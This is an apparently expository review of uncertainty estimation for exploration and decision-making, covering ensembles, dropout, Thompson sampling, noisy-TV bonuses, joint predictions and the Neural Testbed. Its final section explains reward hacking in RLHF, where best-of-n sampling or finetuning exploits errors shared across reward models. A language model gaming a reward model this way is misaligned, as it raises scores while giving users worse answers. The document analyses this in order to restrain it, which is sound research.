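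Failure detection avoids the problem of scale in another way. In *Coherent Moment Propagation*, Saavedra-Ruiz, Li and colleagues (2026) flag a robot's attempt as a likely failure when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold set from 20 earlier attempts at the task. If every uncertainty were ten times too small, the threshold would be too, and the same attempts would be flagged. Ensembles of just two separately trained policies gave the best results on one group of simulated tasks. But uncertainty can still collapse in newer methods. Saavedra-Ruiz and colleagues found that an existing single-network estimator recovered only 6% to 23% of the variance it was meant to approximate, and proved that its variance shrinks toward zero as the policy computes its actions in more, smaller steps.

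Even a single likelihood-trained network can be useful if the method limits the effect of its variance and keeps supplying relevant data. In the robot experiments of Zhao and colleagues, the squared distance between the agent's action and the reference mean is capped at 0.1 plus six times the reference standard deviation, so the agent could still move about 0.32 from the mean if the standard deviation collapsed to zero. Human operators correct the robot in states it reaches, and the reference policy retrains after every 50 new corrected steps. Retraining only when new data arrive helps prevent its variance from shrinking through repeated training on the same examples.

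With this method, a robot learned to hang a decorative knot on a hook with 100% success after an hour, while a robot that only imitated the corrections fell to 40%. The experiments did not compare the variance-based limit with a constant one, so they do not show how much the variance contributed.

Ensembles have worked in some KL penalties, which does not fit a simple rule against using them. They were competitive on HalfCheetah with 15 demonstrations, and an ensemble reference policy helped in the simulated driving study by Huang, Wu and Lv. Both results would fit this explanation if the agents mostly stayed near states covered by the demonstrations, but neither study tested that. A more direct test would use the resampled ensemble from posterior behavioural cloning in the KL penalty of the shared-mean door experiment. That ensemble worked best with about 100 members on the block task.

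## Why exploration needs variance that falls with evidence

An exploring agent has to try an uncertain action often enough to learn its value, then stop if the action proves inferior. The variance of the agent's estimate is a good guide to when to stop only if that variance falls as relevant data arrive.

### A bandit with two arms

In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses one of several actions, or arms, and receives a random reward whose distribution depends only on that arm. Suppose arm A has a known mean reward of 0.5 and the agent estimates arm B's mean reward at 0.4. B's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, so after n pulls of B the standard error of the estimate is 0.5/√n.

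Thompson sampling draws a plausible value for B from a bell curve around 0.4 and pulls B if the draw is above 0.5. The table shows how often it pulls B with the correct standard error and with two fixed spreads, assuming the estimate stays at 0.4.

| Pulls of B so far | Honest standard error | Chance of pulling B: honest | Spread fixed at 0.2 | Spread collapsed to 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.25 | 34% | 31% | practically 0 |
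| 25 | 0.1 | 16% | 31% | practically 0 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 2.3% | 31% | practically 0 |
| 400 | 0.025 | 0.003% | 31% | practically 0 |

With the fixed spread, the agent pulls B 31% of the time indefinitely. If B's true mean reward is 0.4, that means about 3,100 pulls in the first 10,000 steps and a loss of about 310 in reward. With the correct standard error, the agent pulls B about 170 times over the same period and loses about 17.

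The collapsed spread does no harm if B really is worse. But if B's mean reward is 0.6, four pulls still average 0.4 or less about 21% of the time. In those cases, an agent with a spread of 0.01 abandons B and loses an average of 0.1 in reward on every later step. The correct standard error of 0.25 would have kept it trying B.

Upper confidence bound methods choose the arm with the highest optimistic estimate, usually the mean plus a multiple of the standard error. With a multiple of 2 and a correct standard error, B's bound is 0.9 after four pulls, so the agent tries B again. The bound falls to 0.5 after 100 pulls, and from then on A is at least as attractive. A wrong spread does more damage in these methods than in Thompson sampling. If the spread is fixed at 0.2, B's bound stays at 0.8 and the agent never pulls A again. The collapsed spread gives B a bound of 0.42, so the agent never returns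 to B. Standard versions let the multiple grow slowly with time, so the agent eventually retries an arm it has stopped pulling, but a badly collapsed spread can make the wait extremely long.

Osband and colleagues use a two-armed example to prove that Thompson sampling with dropout never stops wasting pulls on the worse arm. One arm gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the other does so slightly more often. If the dropout mask switches off every unit that estimates the better arm, the agent has at least an even chance of choosing the worse one. With d units and a drop rate of p, such a mask has probability pᵈ, however many rewards the agent has seen. For ten units and a drop rate of 0.5, this guarantees at least one wrong choice in about 2,000 on average, a bound they call very conservative. Even at that rate, the total loss grows in proportion to time, while under suitable forms of Thompson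 sampling it grows only logarithmically.

Sampling from the noise in the rewards has the same effect. Some algorithms learn the whole distribution of returns that follow an action, which describes aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose one arm gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability, another always gives 0.9, and the agent knows this. If it draws a reward for each arm from these distributions and takes the arm with the higher draw, it chooses the first arm half the time and loses 0.2 per step on average. Thompson sampling should draw from the agent's uncertainty about each arm's average reward, which is zero in this example.

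### Exploration over many steps

In longer tasks, an action may lead to reward only through the states it makes reachable later. Osband and colleagues address this with an ensemble of value functions. At the start of each episode, their agent picks one member at random, and until the episode ends it takes the actions to which that member assigns the highest value. Keeping the same member lets the agent follow a coordinated plan. If it instead chose randomly between two actions at every step, it would complete a particular sequence of 20 actions about once in a million attempts.

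For such plans to form, uncertainty about a distant state must also make earlier states uncertain. Suppose state s₁ always leads to state s₂ without a reward, and the agent is unsure of the value of s₂. Ignoring discounting, it should be equally unsure of the value of s₁. Many Bayesian methods for reinforcement learning instead treat the two values as independent random variables, X for s₁ and Y for s₂, and minimise the expected squared difference between them:

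$$\mathrm{E}\big[(X-Y)^2\big]=(\mu_X-\mu_Y)^2+\sigma_X^2+\sigma_Y^2$$

The minimum has σ_X = 0, so training removes all uncertainty from s₁, even if the uncertainty at s₂ was exactly right. An ensemble avoids this if each member trains on its own estimate of s₂. Members that disagree about s₂ then disagree about s₁, and the agent has a reason to go there.

Osband and colleagues mainly test agents on a family of N-by-N grids. The agent starts at the top left and drops one row at each step. One action moves it left and the other moves it right, but the action that moves it right varies from state to state. Each move right incurs a penalty of 0.01/N, and the agent receives the reward of 1 only if it moves right every time. Early on, the agent therefore learns that moving right is slightly worse than moving left. An agent that explores by taking random actions needs about 2ᴺ episodes to find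 the reward.

Osband and colleagues trained ensembles of 20 networks on grids up to N = 60. With randomised priors, which add a fixed random network to each member, learning time grew roughly as N³. Ensembles that used only resampling did much better than random actions but failed on the larger grids. Dropout also scaled poorly, even after they tuned its rate and tried changing the mask every episode or every step.

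The priors help because they make some members predict high values for states the agent has never visited. When the agent picks one of these members, it accepts several small losses to reach such a state. It then learns the state's real value, and the members' estimates of it converge. No prior has to contain a good policy, since different members lead the agent to explore different states.

These experiments did not include an ordinary deep ensemble, which does not resample its data. A small regression example suggests it would have done no better. Osband and colleagues fitted 11 points whose targets were all zero except at the right-hand end. The ordinary ensemble had almost no variance anywhere. The ensemble trained on resampled data had high variance to the right of the data, where the non-zero target mattered, but almost none to the left.

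Randomised priors also helped in a task with continuous states, where a cart had to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. The agent received a small penalty for moving and a reward only for success. The ensemble with priors learned the task, while no other method earned a positive reward. If the scale of the priors was too small, the agent soon settled on standing still, and if it was large, the agent took longer to overcome their influence.

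### Counting the right evidence

An algorithm may not need an ensemble if it can supply uncertainty another way. *Bayesian Neural Networks via Dirichlet Process Priors on the Data-Generating Distribution* (Vashishtha, 2026) uses a single network. Before each episode, the algorithm generates 50 artificial transitions, spread over all states and actions, with random rewards between 0 and 1. It trains the network on a weighted mixture of these and real experience, then keeps the network fixed until the episode ends. The artificial rewards, like random priors, make some unvisited states look promising.

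The invented data's influence has to decline as the agent learns, and the rate of decline depends on what counts as evidence. In the settings used for the grid task, the expected weight of the invented data is 4/(4 + n), where n measures the evidence so far. If n counted every stored transition, 10,000 uneventful steps would reduce this weight to 0.04%, even if those steps revealed nothing about the unexplored part of the grid. Vashishtha instead increases n in proportion to how badly the network predicted each transition's value, up to a limit. Familiar steps then add little to n, while discovering the reward makes the weight fall quickly.

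On the 20-by-20 grid, this method took 602 episodes on average to learn the best policy, while an ensemble of 20 networks with randomised priors took 5,210. Without the invented transitions, the single network failed in all ten runs, because resampling alone again did not lead it to predict a reward. The comparison with the ensemble is not quite even, because the invented rewards are never negative and cover every state in the grid. A random prior network does not have this built-in optimism or a list of possible states.

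Vashishtha also compared the methods on a regression problem with a ring of data around an empty centre. Disagreement between the members of an ordinary deep ensemble was 4.8 times as high in the centre as on the ring. The ratio was 3.8 with randomised priors and 2.2 with dropout. By this measure, the ordinary ensemble detected the gap well. Its weakness in exploration seems to come largely from learning on rewards that are all zero, which a regression test with varied targets does not reproduce. The single-network method also matched or beat ensembles on the Wheel Bandit, a problem from a 2018 comparison of Bayesian networks for Thompson sampling by Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek.

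### Value heads that stop disagreeing

Even with randomised priors, disagreement can fade too soon. In *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators*, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) trained five value heads (networks that estimate future return), each with its own fixed random prior. They used two 10-by-10 grid worlds, one containing butterflies that moved at random and the other a maze.

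In the butterfly world, the variance across the heads averaged 5.9 × 10⁻⁴ during the first tenth of training and 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ during the last fifth. In the maze, it ended at 8.6 × 10⁻⁸. Some of this decline is appropriate, since an agent that takes 200,000 steps or more in such a small world has little left to learn. But in the butterfly world, the variance fell about 1,200-fold while a bonus based on visit counts fell about eightfold. Visit counts are also an imperfect measure of ignorance, but the difference suggests that disagreement among the heads fell much faster than the agent gained information.

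Furutanpey and Dustdar attribute the collapse to shared training targets. All five heads estimated the value of the same reference policy under the same rewards. That problem has one solution, and the heads converged on it despite their priors. In the algorithm of Osband and colleagues, each member instead learns from its own half of the data and assumes that the agent will follow that member's own preferred actions, so the members can differ more. The collapse is therefore a warning about how an ensemble is trained, and it comes from only two small worlds. In both, the variance had become too small to affect the agent's reward, so the visit counts supplied the exploration bonus.

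### The noisy-television trap

A disagreement bonus uses the variance between ensemble members more directly. The members predict what the agent will observe next, and the agent receives an extra reward wherever their predictions differ. Its total reward is

$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \beta\,\mathrm{Var}_m\big[f_m(s,a)\big]$$

where fₘ(s, a) is the prediction of member m for action a in state s, and β sets the weight of the bonus. Other methods reward the agent for the prediction error of a single network, on the assumption that the error will shrink once the agent has learned what happens there.

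Random noise breaks this assumption. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) describes the standard example, a television that shows static. The next image is unpredictable however long the agent watches, so the prediction error stays high. An agent that seeks out prediction error may stay in front of the screen and leave the rest of the building unexplored.

The best possible prediction for one pixel of the static is its average brightness. If the noise variance is 1, a network that estimates this average from n frames has an expected squared error of 1 + 1/n, which never falls below 1. If several networks estimate the average from separate samples of n frames, the variance between them is 1/n, which goes to zero. A bonus based on disagreement therefore attracts the agent to the television only until the networks have learned the average, which takes longer when the noise is stronger.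 If the noise variance is 100, bringing the disagreement down to 0.01 takes 10,000 frames instead of 100.

Experiments support both parts of this account. Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026), in *CIG*, tested seven exploration methods in grid worlds with locked doors and hidden objects. In one version of each world, some of the agent's actions triggered random observations. The number of tasks completed dropped to near zero for five of the methods. The two that still succeeded were both based on ensemble disagreement. Joseph and colleagues overstate the case when they describe such methods as immune to this kind of noise by construction. When an agent with a plain disagreement bonus controlled a four-legged robot in a maze, noise clearly reduced the area it explored.

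Hou and colleagues found a similar loss on a task where a car must build up speed to climb a hill. They divided the car's possible positions and speeds into 100 cells and counted how many the agent visited. In the noisy version, the agent had an extra action that froze the car and displayed random numbers.

| Bonus | Cells visited, no noise | Cells visited, with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble disagreement | 91% | 61% |
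| Learning progress | 77% | 67% |
| Random network distillation | 46% | 28% |
| Prediction error in learned features | 91% | 13% |

Coverage fell by a third with disagreement and by much more with prediction error, even though the prediction-error method used features meant to exclude whatever the agent cannot control.

The learning-progress bonus is the method that Hou and colleagues propose. It rewards the agent when its predictions improve:

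1. One network predicts the next observation, and the algorithm records the logarithm of its squared error.
2. Another network learns to predict how large that error was before the latest round of training.
3. The bonus is the earlier error minus the current one.

Static yields little progress. In the one-pixel example, going from 10 frames to 20 reduces the expected squared error from 1.10 to 1.05, which gives a bonus of about 0.05. Halving the error on something predictable gives a bonus of 0.69. The method needs no variance estimate, so it doesn't depend on whether an ensemble's disagreement is the right size.

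The learning-progress bonus also has a weakness, which is that it disappears if training stalls on something learnable. This might help explain why disagreement covered more of the hill task without noise. With noise, learning progress led by six percentage points, but its coverage had a standard deviation of 15 points across just five runs, so the lead could be chance. Hou and colleagues prove that the bonus is at least proportional to the information gain and that the two reach zero together. This is weaker than their claim that the bonus is a monotone indicator of information gain, meaning that it rises whenever the agent learns more, so the larger of two bonuses could still come from the less informative experience.

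### Evidence the agent only plans to collect

Many agents plan by imagining short sequences of steps with a learned model. An ordinary disagreement bonus for a given state stays the same during the sequence, because the ensemble does not retrain on imagined data. A plan that visits the same uncertain corridor 15 times can therefore earn the full bonus 15 times, although the first visit would supply much of the information.

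Joseph and colleagues correct for this with a reward they call conditional information gain. At step t of an imagined sequence it is

$$r_t=\log\Big(K_{tt}+\sigma^2 d-\mathbf{k}^{\top}\tilde K^{-1}\mathbf{k}\Big)$$

Here K_tt is the ensemble's disagreement at that step, and σ²d is the estimated noise summed over the d predicted quantities. The vector **k** measures how closely the pattern of disagreement at that step matches the patterns at earlier steps. K̃ holds the same comparisons among the earlier steps, with the noise added along its diagonal. The last term removes the disagreement that the earlier steps should already resolve. It has the same form as the reduction in a Gaussian process's variance after new observations.

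Suppose the disagreement is 4 at each of two steps and the noise term is 1. If the two steps involve unrelated questions, **k** is 0 and the reward for the later step is log 5, or 1.61. If they involve exactly the same question, **k** is 4, and the reward is log(5 − 16/5), or 0.59.

In a noise-free world of connected rooms, this reward led to about ten times as many completed tasks as plain disagreement did. Both methods used the same type of ensemble with the same training, so the gain came from how the algorithm used the disagreement. In the four-legged robot's maze, Joseph and colleagues removed parts of the formula and found that the correction for earlier steps accounted for most of the faster learning. The noise term had no clear effect of its own. On some tasks, simpler bonuses did as well or better.

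### How much calibration matters

Malik and colleagues provide direct evidence that recalibration can improve an agent's decisions. In one test, they used bandits in which the best arm depends on features the agent sees before each choice. The agent predicted each arm's reward with a linear model and chose the arm with the highest upper confidence bound. Over 2,000 choices, they compared this agent with one that also recalibrated its predicted distributions.

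| Dataset | Ordinary, total reward | Recalibrated, total reward | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, truly linear | 1,210 | 1,210 | 1,232 |
| Mushroom | 1,429 | 1,676 | 3,122 |
| Covertype | 558 | 678 | 1,200 |
| Adult | 131 | 199 | 1,200 |
| Census | 208 | 604 | 1,200 |

Recalibration made no difference on the artificial data, where the linear model was correct and its uncertainty was already sound. It helped on the real datasets, where the model was wrong, though even the recalibrated version stayed far below the best possible reward. Malik and colleagues found that, without recalibration, the algorithm systematically underestimated the reward of the best arm and overestimated the reward of the arm it chose instead. Recalibration can shift a whole predicted distribution, so some of the gain may have come from correcting these estimates, not only from better variances.

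They also tested recalibration with Monte Carlo dropout on a task in which an agent orders perishable goods for a shop before knowing the demand. The loss was the number of units wasted plus the number customers wanted but could not buy. Recalibrating the dropout network's forecasts cut this loss from 20,506 to 16,793. Demand did not depend on the agent's orders, so recalibration suited this task better than it suits exploration.

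Their most striking result was on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner. They added a recalibration layer to the ensemble model of Chua and colleagues, then the leading approach, and retrained the layer after every trial. The recalibrated agent matched the original's performance with half as many samples, and came close to the best known reward after about 180,000 steps. On two other control tasks, it did at least as well as the original. The agent plans for reward and receives no bonus for visiting uncertain states, so the improvement may come from more accurate planning instead of better exploration.

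Malik and colleagues suggest that uncalibrated forecasts could still work if they rank the agent's actions correctly, but they do not test this. In the bandit example, exploration can still work despite some errors of scale. If the standard error is always twice its correct value, the chance of pulling B falls to 2.3% after 400 pulls instead of 100. The agent wastes more pulls on B, but it does stop pulling it. A constant factor matters even less when an exploration bonus is the agent's only reward, because multiplying or dividing every bonus by 100 leaves the best policy unchanged. When there is also a task reward, the designer can compensate for a constant factor by changing β.

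Several experiments are consistent with this. In all 15 runs of Furutanpey and Dustdar's maze, agents that used disagreement or random network distillation learned at some point to reach the exit reliably. Neither bonus was a calibrated uncertainty, and both methods divided the bonus by its running standard deviation, which discards its absolute scale. Furutanpey and Dustdar's own method, which they derived more carefully from information gain, reached the exit in 79% of episodes at its peak. Disagreement did worse in the butterfly world, where the agent caught 1.7 butterflies per episode and a random walk caught 2.3. But the agent received no reward for catching butterflies, so this score is a poor measure of how well it explored.

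Sancaktar, Blaes and Martius (2022), in *Curious Exploration via Structured World Models Yields Zero-Shot Object Manipulation*, show that it matters where disagreement is high. Their agent could move around a playground and push objects, and it planned its actions to maximise the raw disagreement among five networks. When the networks represented each object separately, disagreement was concentrated around the objects after 25 rounds of training, and the agent soon began to push them. Ordinary networks needed more than 100 rounds and also disagreed strongly near the walls. In a related experiment with a simulated robot arm, the models learned during exploration were good enough to plan stacking and throwing without further training. Sancaktar and colleagues did not recalibrate the disagreement in either experiment.

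Even a correct ranking of states is not always enough, because an agent chooses between whole paths. Suppose one path visits two states with bonuses of 3 each, and another visits states with bonuses of 5 and 0. The first path has the higher total, 6 against 5. Squaring every bonus preserves the order of the states but changes the totals to 18 and 25, so the agent prefers the second path.

An accurate count of visits does not ensure efficient exploration either. On the N-by-N grids, Osband and colleagues gave one agent a bonus proportional to 1/√n, where n was the exact number of visits to a state. This bonus falls with evidence, but the agent still learned much more slowly than the ensemble with randomised priors, whatever the size of the bonus. Osband and colleagues suggest that such bonuses are inefficient at carrying uncertainty back through many steps.

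## Why accurate single predictions can still mislead a sequence of decisions

Suppose two models each predict a 50% chance of heads for each of a coin's next 100 tosses. Model A treats the tosses as independent. Model B assumes the coin has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. If the first toss lands heads, Model A still predicts a 50% chance of heads on the second, while Model B predicts 100%.

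Suppose half the coins really are double-headed and the other half double-tailed. Half of all tosses land heads, so both models are perfectly calibrated on single outcomes. But only Model B predicts that one toss determines the other 99, and a learning algorithm needs that information to choose where to gather data.

### Scoring several outcomes together

A single prediction, often called a marginal prediction, gives probabilities for one outcome at one input. A joint prediction gives a probability to every combination of outcomes at several inputs. Wen, Osband and colleagues (2021), in *From Predictions to Decisions*, score joint predictions with the joint log-loss, which for τ inputs is

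$$-\mathrm{E}\big[\log \hat P(y_1,\dots,y_\tau \mid x_1,\dots,x_\tau)\big]$$

Here P̂ is the probability the model assigns to the outcomes that actually occur, and lower losses are better. When τ = 1, this is the ordinary log score, and both models score log 2, or 0.69, on the trick coins. Over 100 tosses, Model A assigns the observed sequence a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, for a loss of 69.3, while Model B assigns it ½, for a loss of 0.69. If the coins were fair, Model B would assign nearly every sequence a probability of zero, and its loss would be infinite.

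The joint loss also equals the sum of the losses from predicting the outcomes one at a time and updating the model by Bayes' rule after each, as Kirsch, Kossen and Gal (2022) explain in *Marginal and Joint Cross-Entropies & Predictives for Online Bayesian Inference, Active Learning*. It therefore measures how well a model would learn from new outcomes.

An ensemble of M members makes a joint prediction by averaging the members' joint probabilities:

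$$\hat P(y_1,\dots,y_\tau)=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\prod_{t=1}^{\tau}p_m(y_t\mid x_t)$$

Monte Carlo dropout does the same with masks in place of members, keeping each mask fixed across the inputs. For two tosses of one coin, the formula gives the probability of two heads as the variance of the members' probabilities of heads plus the square of their mean. If every member gives 0.5, the variance is 0 and the result is 0.25, as in Model A. If half the members give 1 and half give 0, the variance is 0.25 and the result is 0.5, as in Model B. Joint predictions therefore depend on how much the members disagree, while a single prediction gives only their mean.

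### From joint predictions to decisions

Wen and colleagues first prove that good joint predictions lead to good decisions. Suppose the reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends on τ outcomes. An agent that picks the best action according to its joint prediction then loses at most √(2d) in expected reward, where d is the expected KL divergence from the exact Bayesian prediction to the agent's. If d is 0.02, the loss is at most 0.2.

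They then use a film recommendation problem to show that good single predictions are not enough. A viewer belongs to one of two equally likely types, and the table gives each type's chance of enjoying each film.

| | Film 1 | Film 2 | Film 3 | Film 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First type | 100% | 0% | 73% | 50% |
| Second type | 0% | 100% | 50% | 73% |
| Unknown type | 50% | 50% | 62% | 62% |

A service recommends two films and wants the viewer to enjoy at least one. Based on the last row, it would choose films 3 and 4, but a viewer of either type then has a 13.5% chance of enjoying neither. Films 1 and 2 are almost certain to succeed because a viewer who dislikes one will like the other, but the single predictions do not show this link.

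Joint information can matter even when an agent is judged only on single predictions. Wen and colleagues consider an agent that predicts each outcome before seeing it, then updates its stored parameters using only those parameters and the new example. They show in Theorem 4.1 that if the agent's predictions from time t onward have a total divergence of at most ε from the exact Bayesian ones, its parameters at time t must retain all the information in the past data about the future outcomes jointly, except for at most ε.

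For example, suppose an agent has learned from past data whether a coin is fair or has two identical faces, but if the faces are identical, it doesn't know whether they are heads or tails. The best prediction for the next toss is a 50% chance of heads in both cases. If the agent stores only this number, it cannot tell after seeing heads whether the chance of heads on the following toss is 50% or 100%.

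The theorem constrains an agent's network only when the agent's memory is limited. An agent that stores every past example and retrains on all of them meets the condition automatically, even if its network's joint predictions are poor. Many reinforcement learning agents keep a large replay buffer, so the theorem constrains their networks less.

In a bandit, the agent's choices determine what it observes. Suppose 99 arms each give a reward of 1 with probability 1/2, and a hundredth gives that reward either always or never, with equal probability. Every arm has the same single prediction, a 1/2 chance of reward. The best plan is to try the hundredth arm first and keep pulling it if it gives a reward. An agent that uses only single predictions has no reason to prefer that arm and takes about 100 pulls on average to find it.

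Wen and colleagues also give a guarantee for a version of Thompson sampling with K arms. If the agent can predict τ rounds of outcomes for all the arms to within a divergence of ε, the reward it loses over T steps is at most

$$\sqrt{\tfrac12 KT\log K}+\Big(\frac{K}{\sqrt{2\tau}}+\sqrt{2\epsilon}\Big)T$$

The first term is the bound for exact Thompson sampling. The second can be large. With ten arms and τ = 10, K/√(2τ) is 2.2 per step, although no agent can lose more than 1 per step. Reducing it to 0.1 requires τ = 5,000. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that a test on ten outcomes will identify agents that make good decisions, and experiments are needed to find out whether it does.

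### The Neural Testbed

Osband, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *The Neural Testbed*, compare methods on artificial problems whose true probabilities are known:

1. Draw a random network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 50 units. Its outputs give the true probabilities of two classes.
2. Draw between 1 and 1,000 training inputs from a normal distribution, and label them at random with those probabilities.
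3. Train a method on these examples.
4. Measure the KL divergence from the true probabilities to the method's predictions, for one new input and for ten together.

They repeat this at three noise levels and tune every method on a combination of the two scores. Besides ensembles and dropout, they test Bayes by backprop, which learns a distribution for each weight; hypermodels, which generate a network's weights from a random input; and Langevin sampling, which adds noise to gradient descent to draw networks from an approximate posterior.

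| Method | Error on one outcome | Error on ten outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.129 | 1.367 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.128 | 1.356 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.128 | 1.347 |
| Bayes by backprop | 0.129 | 1.375 |
| Hypermodel with random priors | 0.130 | 1.107 |
| Ensemble with random priors | 0.129 | 1.015 |
| Langevin sampling | 0.122 | 0.947 |

A single network treats all ten outcomes as independent. The ordinary ensemble and dropout beat it by less than 2% on joint predictions, so the disagreement among each method's predictions gave almost no useful information about how the outcomes depended on one another. Adding random priors to the ensemble cut its error on joint predictions by about a quarter, mainly when there were few training examples.

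Osband and colleagues then used the methods for Thompson sampling in a bandit with 1,000 arms, each a point in a 50-dimensional space. They left out Langevin sampling because it was too slow. Over 50,000 steps, the reward lost by the other six methods correlated strongly with their errors in joint predictions but not significantly with their errors in single predictions.

The missing correlation is weak evidence because the single errors of those six methods vary so little, from 0.128 to 0.130. The experiment shows that methods with equally good single predictions can lead to very different decisions, but it doesn't show that single accuracy is unimportant. The joint errors are also much lower for the two methods that use random priors than for the other four, so some other effect of those priors could explain part of the correlation between joint error and decision quality.

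The priors also had a built-in advantage. Osband and colleagues drew the ensemble's random prior networks from the same distribution as the true networks, which a user could not normally do. They partly addressed this by changing the true networks' activation functions and widths without retuning the methods. The joint errors and bandit results stayed highly correlated across these variants, but every variant was still a small random network. Some of these researchers had also developed the random priors and hypermodels that did well in the testbed, although Langevin sampling, which others had proposed, had the best joint score.

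### Inputs with many dimensions

The joint score becomes uninformative when inputs have many dimensions (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2022, *Evaluating High-Order Predictive Distributions in Deep Learning*). If a bag holds 1,000 coins, each with its own unknown bias, the same coin comes up twice in ten random draws only about 4.5% of the time. A model that treats every toss as an independent 50% chance therefore scores almost as well as the best possible model. Random points in a high-dimensional space are similarly unrelated. In logistic regression with five or more dimensions, the joint scores of the ideal model and an uninformed one did not differ by a factor of two, even with 10,000 inputs.

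Dyadic sampling addresses this by drawing two inputs at random and filling all ten places from those two. Repeating a single input would not be enough, because a model that treats all coins as having the same bias can still get the best possible score when every toss comes from one coin. With two coins, the error shows up in the score because tosses of one wrongly change the model's predictions for the other.

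On a version of the testbed with 100 input dimensions, sampling ten random inputs did not distinguish the methods, while dyadic sampling separated them clearly. The ranking also carried over to ten real datasets, including iris measurements, handwritten digits and CIFAR10. After tuning, the methods made about equally good single predictions on these datasets, but their joint scores differed widely and had a correlation of 0.94 with their joint scores on the testbed.

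This is good evidence that the ranking is not limited to artificial data, though the real datasets involved no decisions. Each example in them also has only one recorded label, so every copy of an image carries the same label. A model therefore scores better if it treats all its uncertainty about an image as something one label would resolve, rather than as noise. Osband and colleagues acknowledge that a method could do well under dyadic sampling and badly on many different inputs.

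### Criticism and later tests

Before dyadic sampling was introduced, Wang, Sun and Grosse (2021) had concluded that measuring log-loss on joint predictions adds little in practice to measuring it on single ones. Kirsch and colleagues explain that this is because randomly chosen examples from a curated dataset rarely carry information about one another. They object that dyadic sampling tests updates on only two inputs at a time. They also argue that single predictions are still the right thing to score when a model will not learn after training.

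In a harder test, Kirsch and colleagues trained dropout networks on handwritten digits and then supplied five more labelled images. Instead of retraining, they reweighted 10,000 dropout passes by how well each predicted the new labels, which is how one uses a joint prediction to update on new data. When the five images were chosen to be informative, reweighting lowered accuracy by 5.7 percentage points, while retraining raised it by 2.0. With five random images, reweighting left accuracy unchanged and retraining raised it by 1.8 points. The researchers suspect that random sampling cannot cover such a large space of weights, so the failure may not be specific to dropout. They expect small ensembles to have trouble too, because there are only a few members to reweight.

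*Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) notes that not every network defines a joint prediction across inputs, and instead has the model predict two outcomes for the same input. These pairs reveal the variance at that input, as the calculation for two heads shows, but not whether an outcome at one input should change the prediction at another, which the film problem required.

*Pretrained Joint Predictions for Scalable Batch Bayesian Optimization of Molecular Designs* (2025) also favours random priors, but cites the testbed's authors for the claim that they greatly improve joint predictions. Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) provide a more independent test in *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*. They call a model coherent if its current prediction equals the average of its predictions after updating on new data, weighted by the probabilities it assigns to that data. Exact Bayesian inference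 always has this property, but approximate methods may not.

One experiment approximated Bayesian linear regression by ignoring the correlations between weights. The approximation's initial single predictions were only 0.045 worse in log-loss than the exact ones. The experiment then used the approximation to choose 100 points to label, one at a time, with a standard formula for information gain. Compared with choosing points by the exact method, this added 0.270 to the average loss, while choosing at random added 0.156. A second formula, which is equivalent to the first for a coherent model, added 0.008. The single predictions were nearly accurate, but the way the first formula used them led to worse choices than random selection.

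Reason and colleagues also built a test modelled on the Neural Testbed, in which each method chose one of ten batches of five points to label. The two formulas always agreed under exact Bayesian inference, but disagreed on 52% of choices for a deep ensemble and 54% for dropout. Dropout was the least coherent of the eight approximate methods. However, the average harm from a disagreement depended mainly on how accurate a method's single predictions were, with a rank correlation of 0.90 across the eight methods, compared with 0.24 for incoherence. The accuracy of single predictions therefore mattered in this test, where the methods differed in it, unlike in the original testbed. The test did not use the joint score, so it does not check that score's correlation with bandit performance.

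The ensemble and dropout networks in this test kept training after each batch, so their later predictions may differ from those implied by reweighting their current members or masks. In *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling*, Mittal, Ma and colleagues (2025) used an algorithm to simulate how a batch of labels would change a model's uncertainty before collecting the labels. Planning even one batch ahead beat common active-learning rules. But they also found a related problem: methods that measure uncertainty well on a fixed dataset often fail to keep it accurate as more data arrive.

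## When uncertainty is used to restrain optimisation

Unlike a test of predictions, which draws its inputs from a fixed source, an optimiser chooses its own inputs and favours those the model overrates. Disagreement within an ensemble can reveal errors that only some members make, but not errors they all share. If the restraint is instead a KL penalty, a reference policy that is properly uncertain in new situations may permit almost anything there.

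### How optimisation finds shared errors

Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way to finetune language models. People compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to score the preferred answer higher. Under the usual Bradley-Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer y to answer y′ for a prompt x is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(x,y)-r(x,y'))}}$$

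where r is the score. The language model then trains to produce answers with high scores, usually with a KL penalty toward its earlier self. A simpler alternative is best-of-n sampling, which returns the highest-scoring of n answers.

Either method can raise the score while making the answers worse if it is pushed far enough. Researchers call this over-optimisation or reward hacking. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) stresses that a reward model can fit the observed comparisons well and still fail as a target. Suppose the model greatly overrates one answer in 1,000. A test on 100 random answers has a 90% chance of missing the fault, but best-of-n sampling with 1,000 answers has a 63% chance of generating at least one overrated answer, which it will then probably return.

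An ensemble helps if its members overrate different answers. In the following made-up example, three reward models score two bad answers.

| | Off-topic answer | Long answer that avoids the question |
|---|---|---|
| Three scores | 3.0, −1.0, −0.5 | 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Lowest score | −1.0 | 1.4 |
| Mean minus half the variance | −1.1 | 1.5 |

Suppose a good answer gets 1.0 from all three models. The first model alone would rank the off-topic answer above it, but all three ensemble rules correct this mistake. The long answer still scores higher than the good one under every rule, and the variance penalty hardly changes its score because the three models score it similarly. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) gives a real example of each kind of error.

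Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, describe the general case. If J models have errors of variance σ² with an average correlation of ρ, then

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{error of the mean})=\sigma^2\Big(\frac1J+\frac{J-1}{J}\rho\Big),\qquad \mathrm{E}[\text{disagreement}]=\sigma^2\,\frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho)$$

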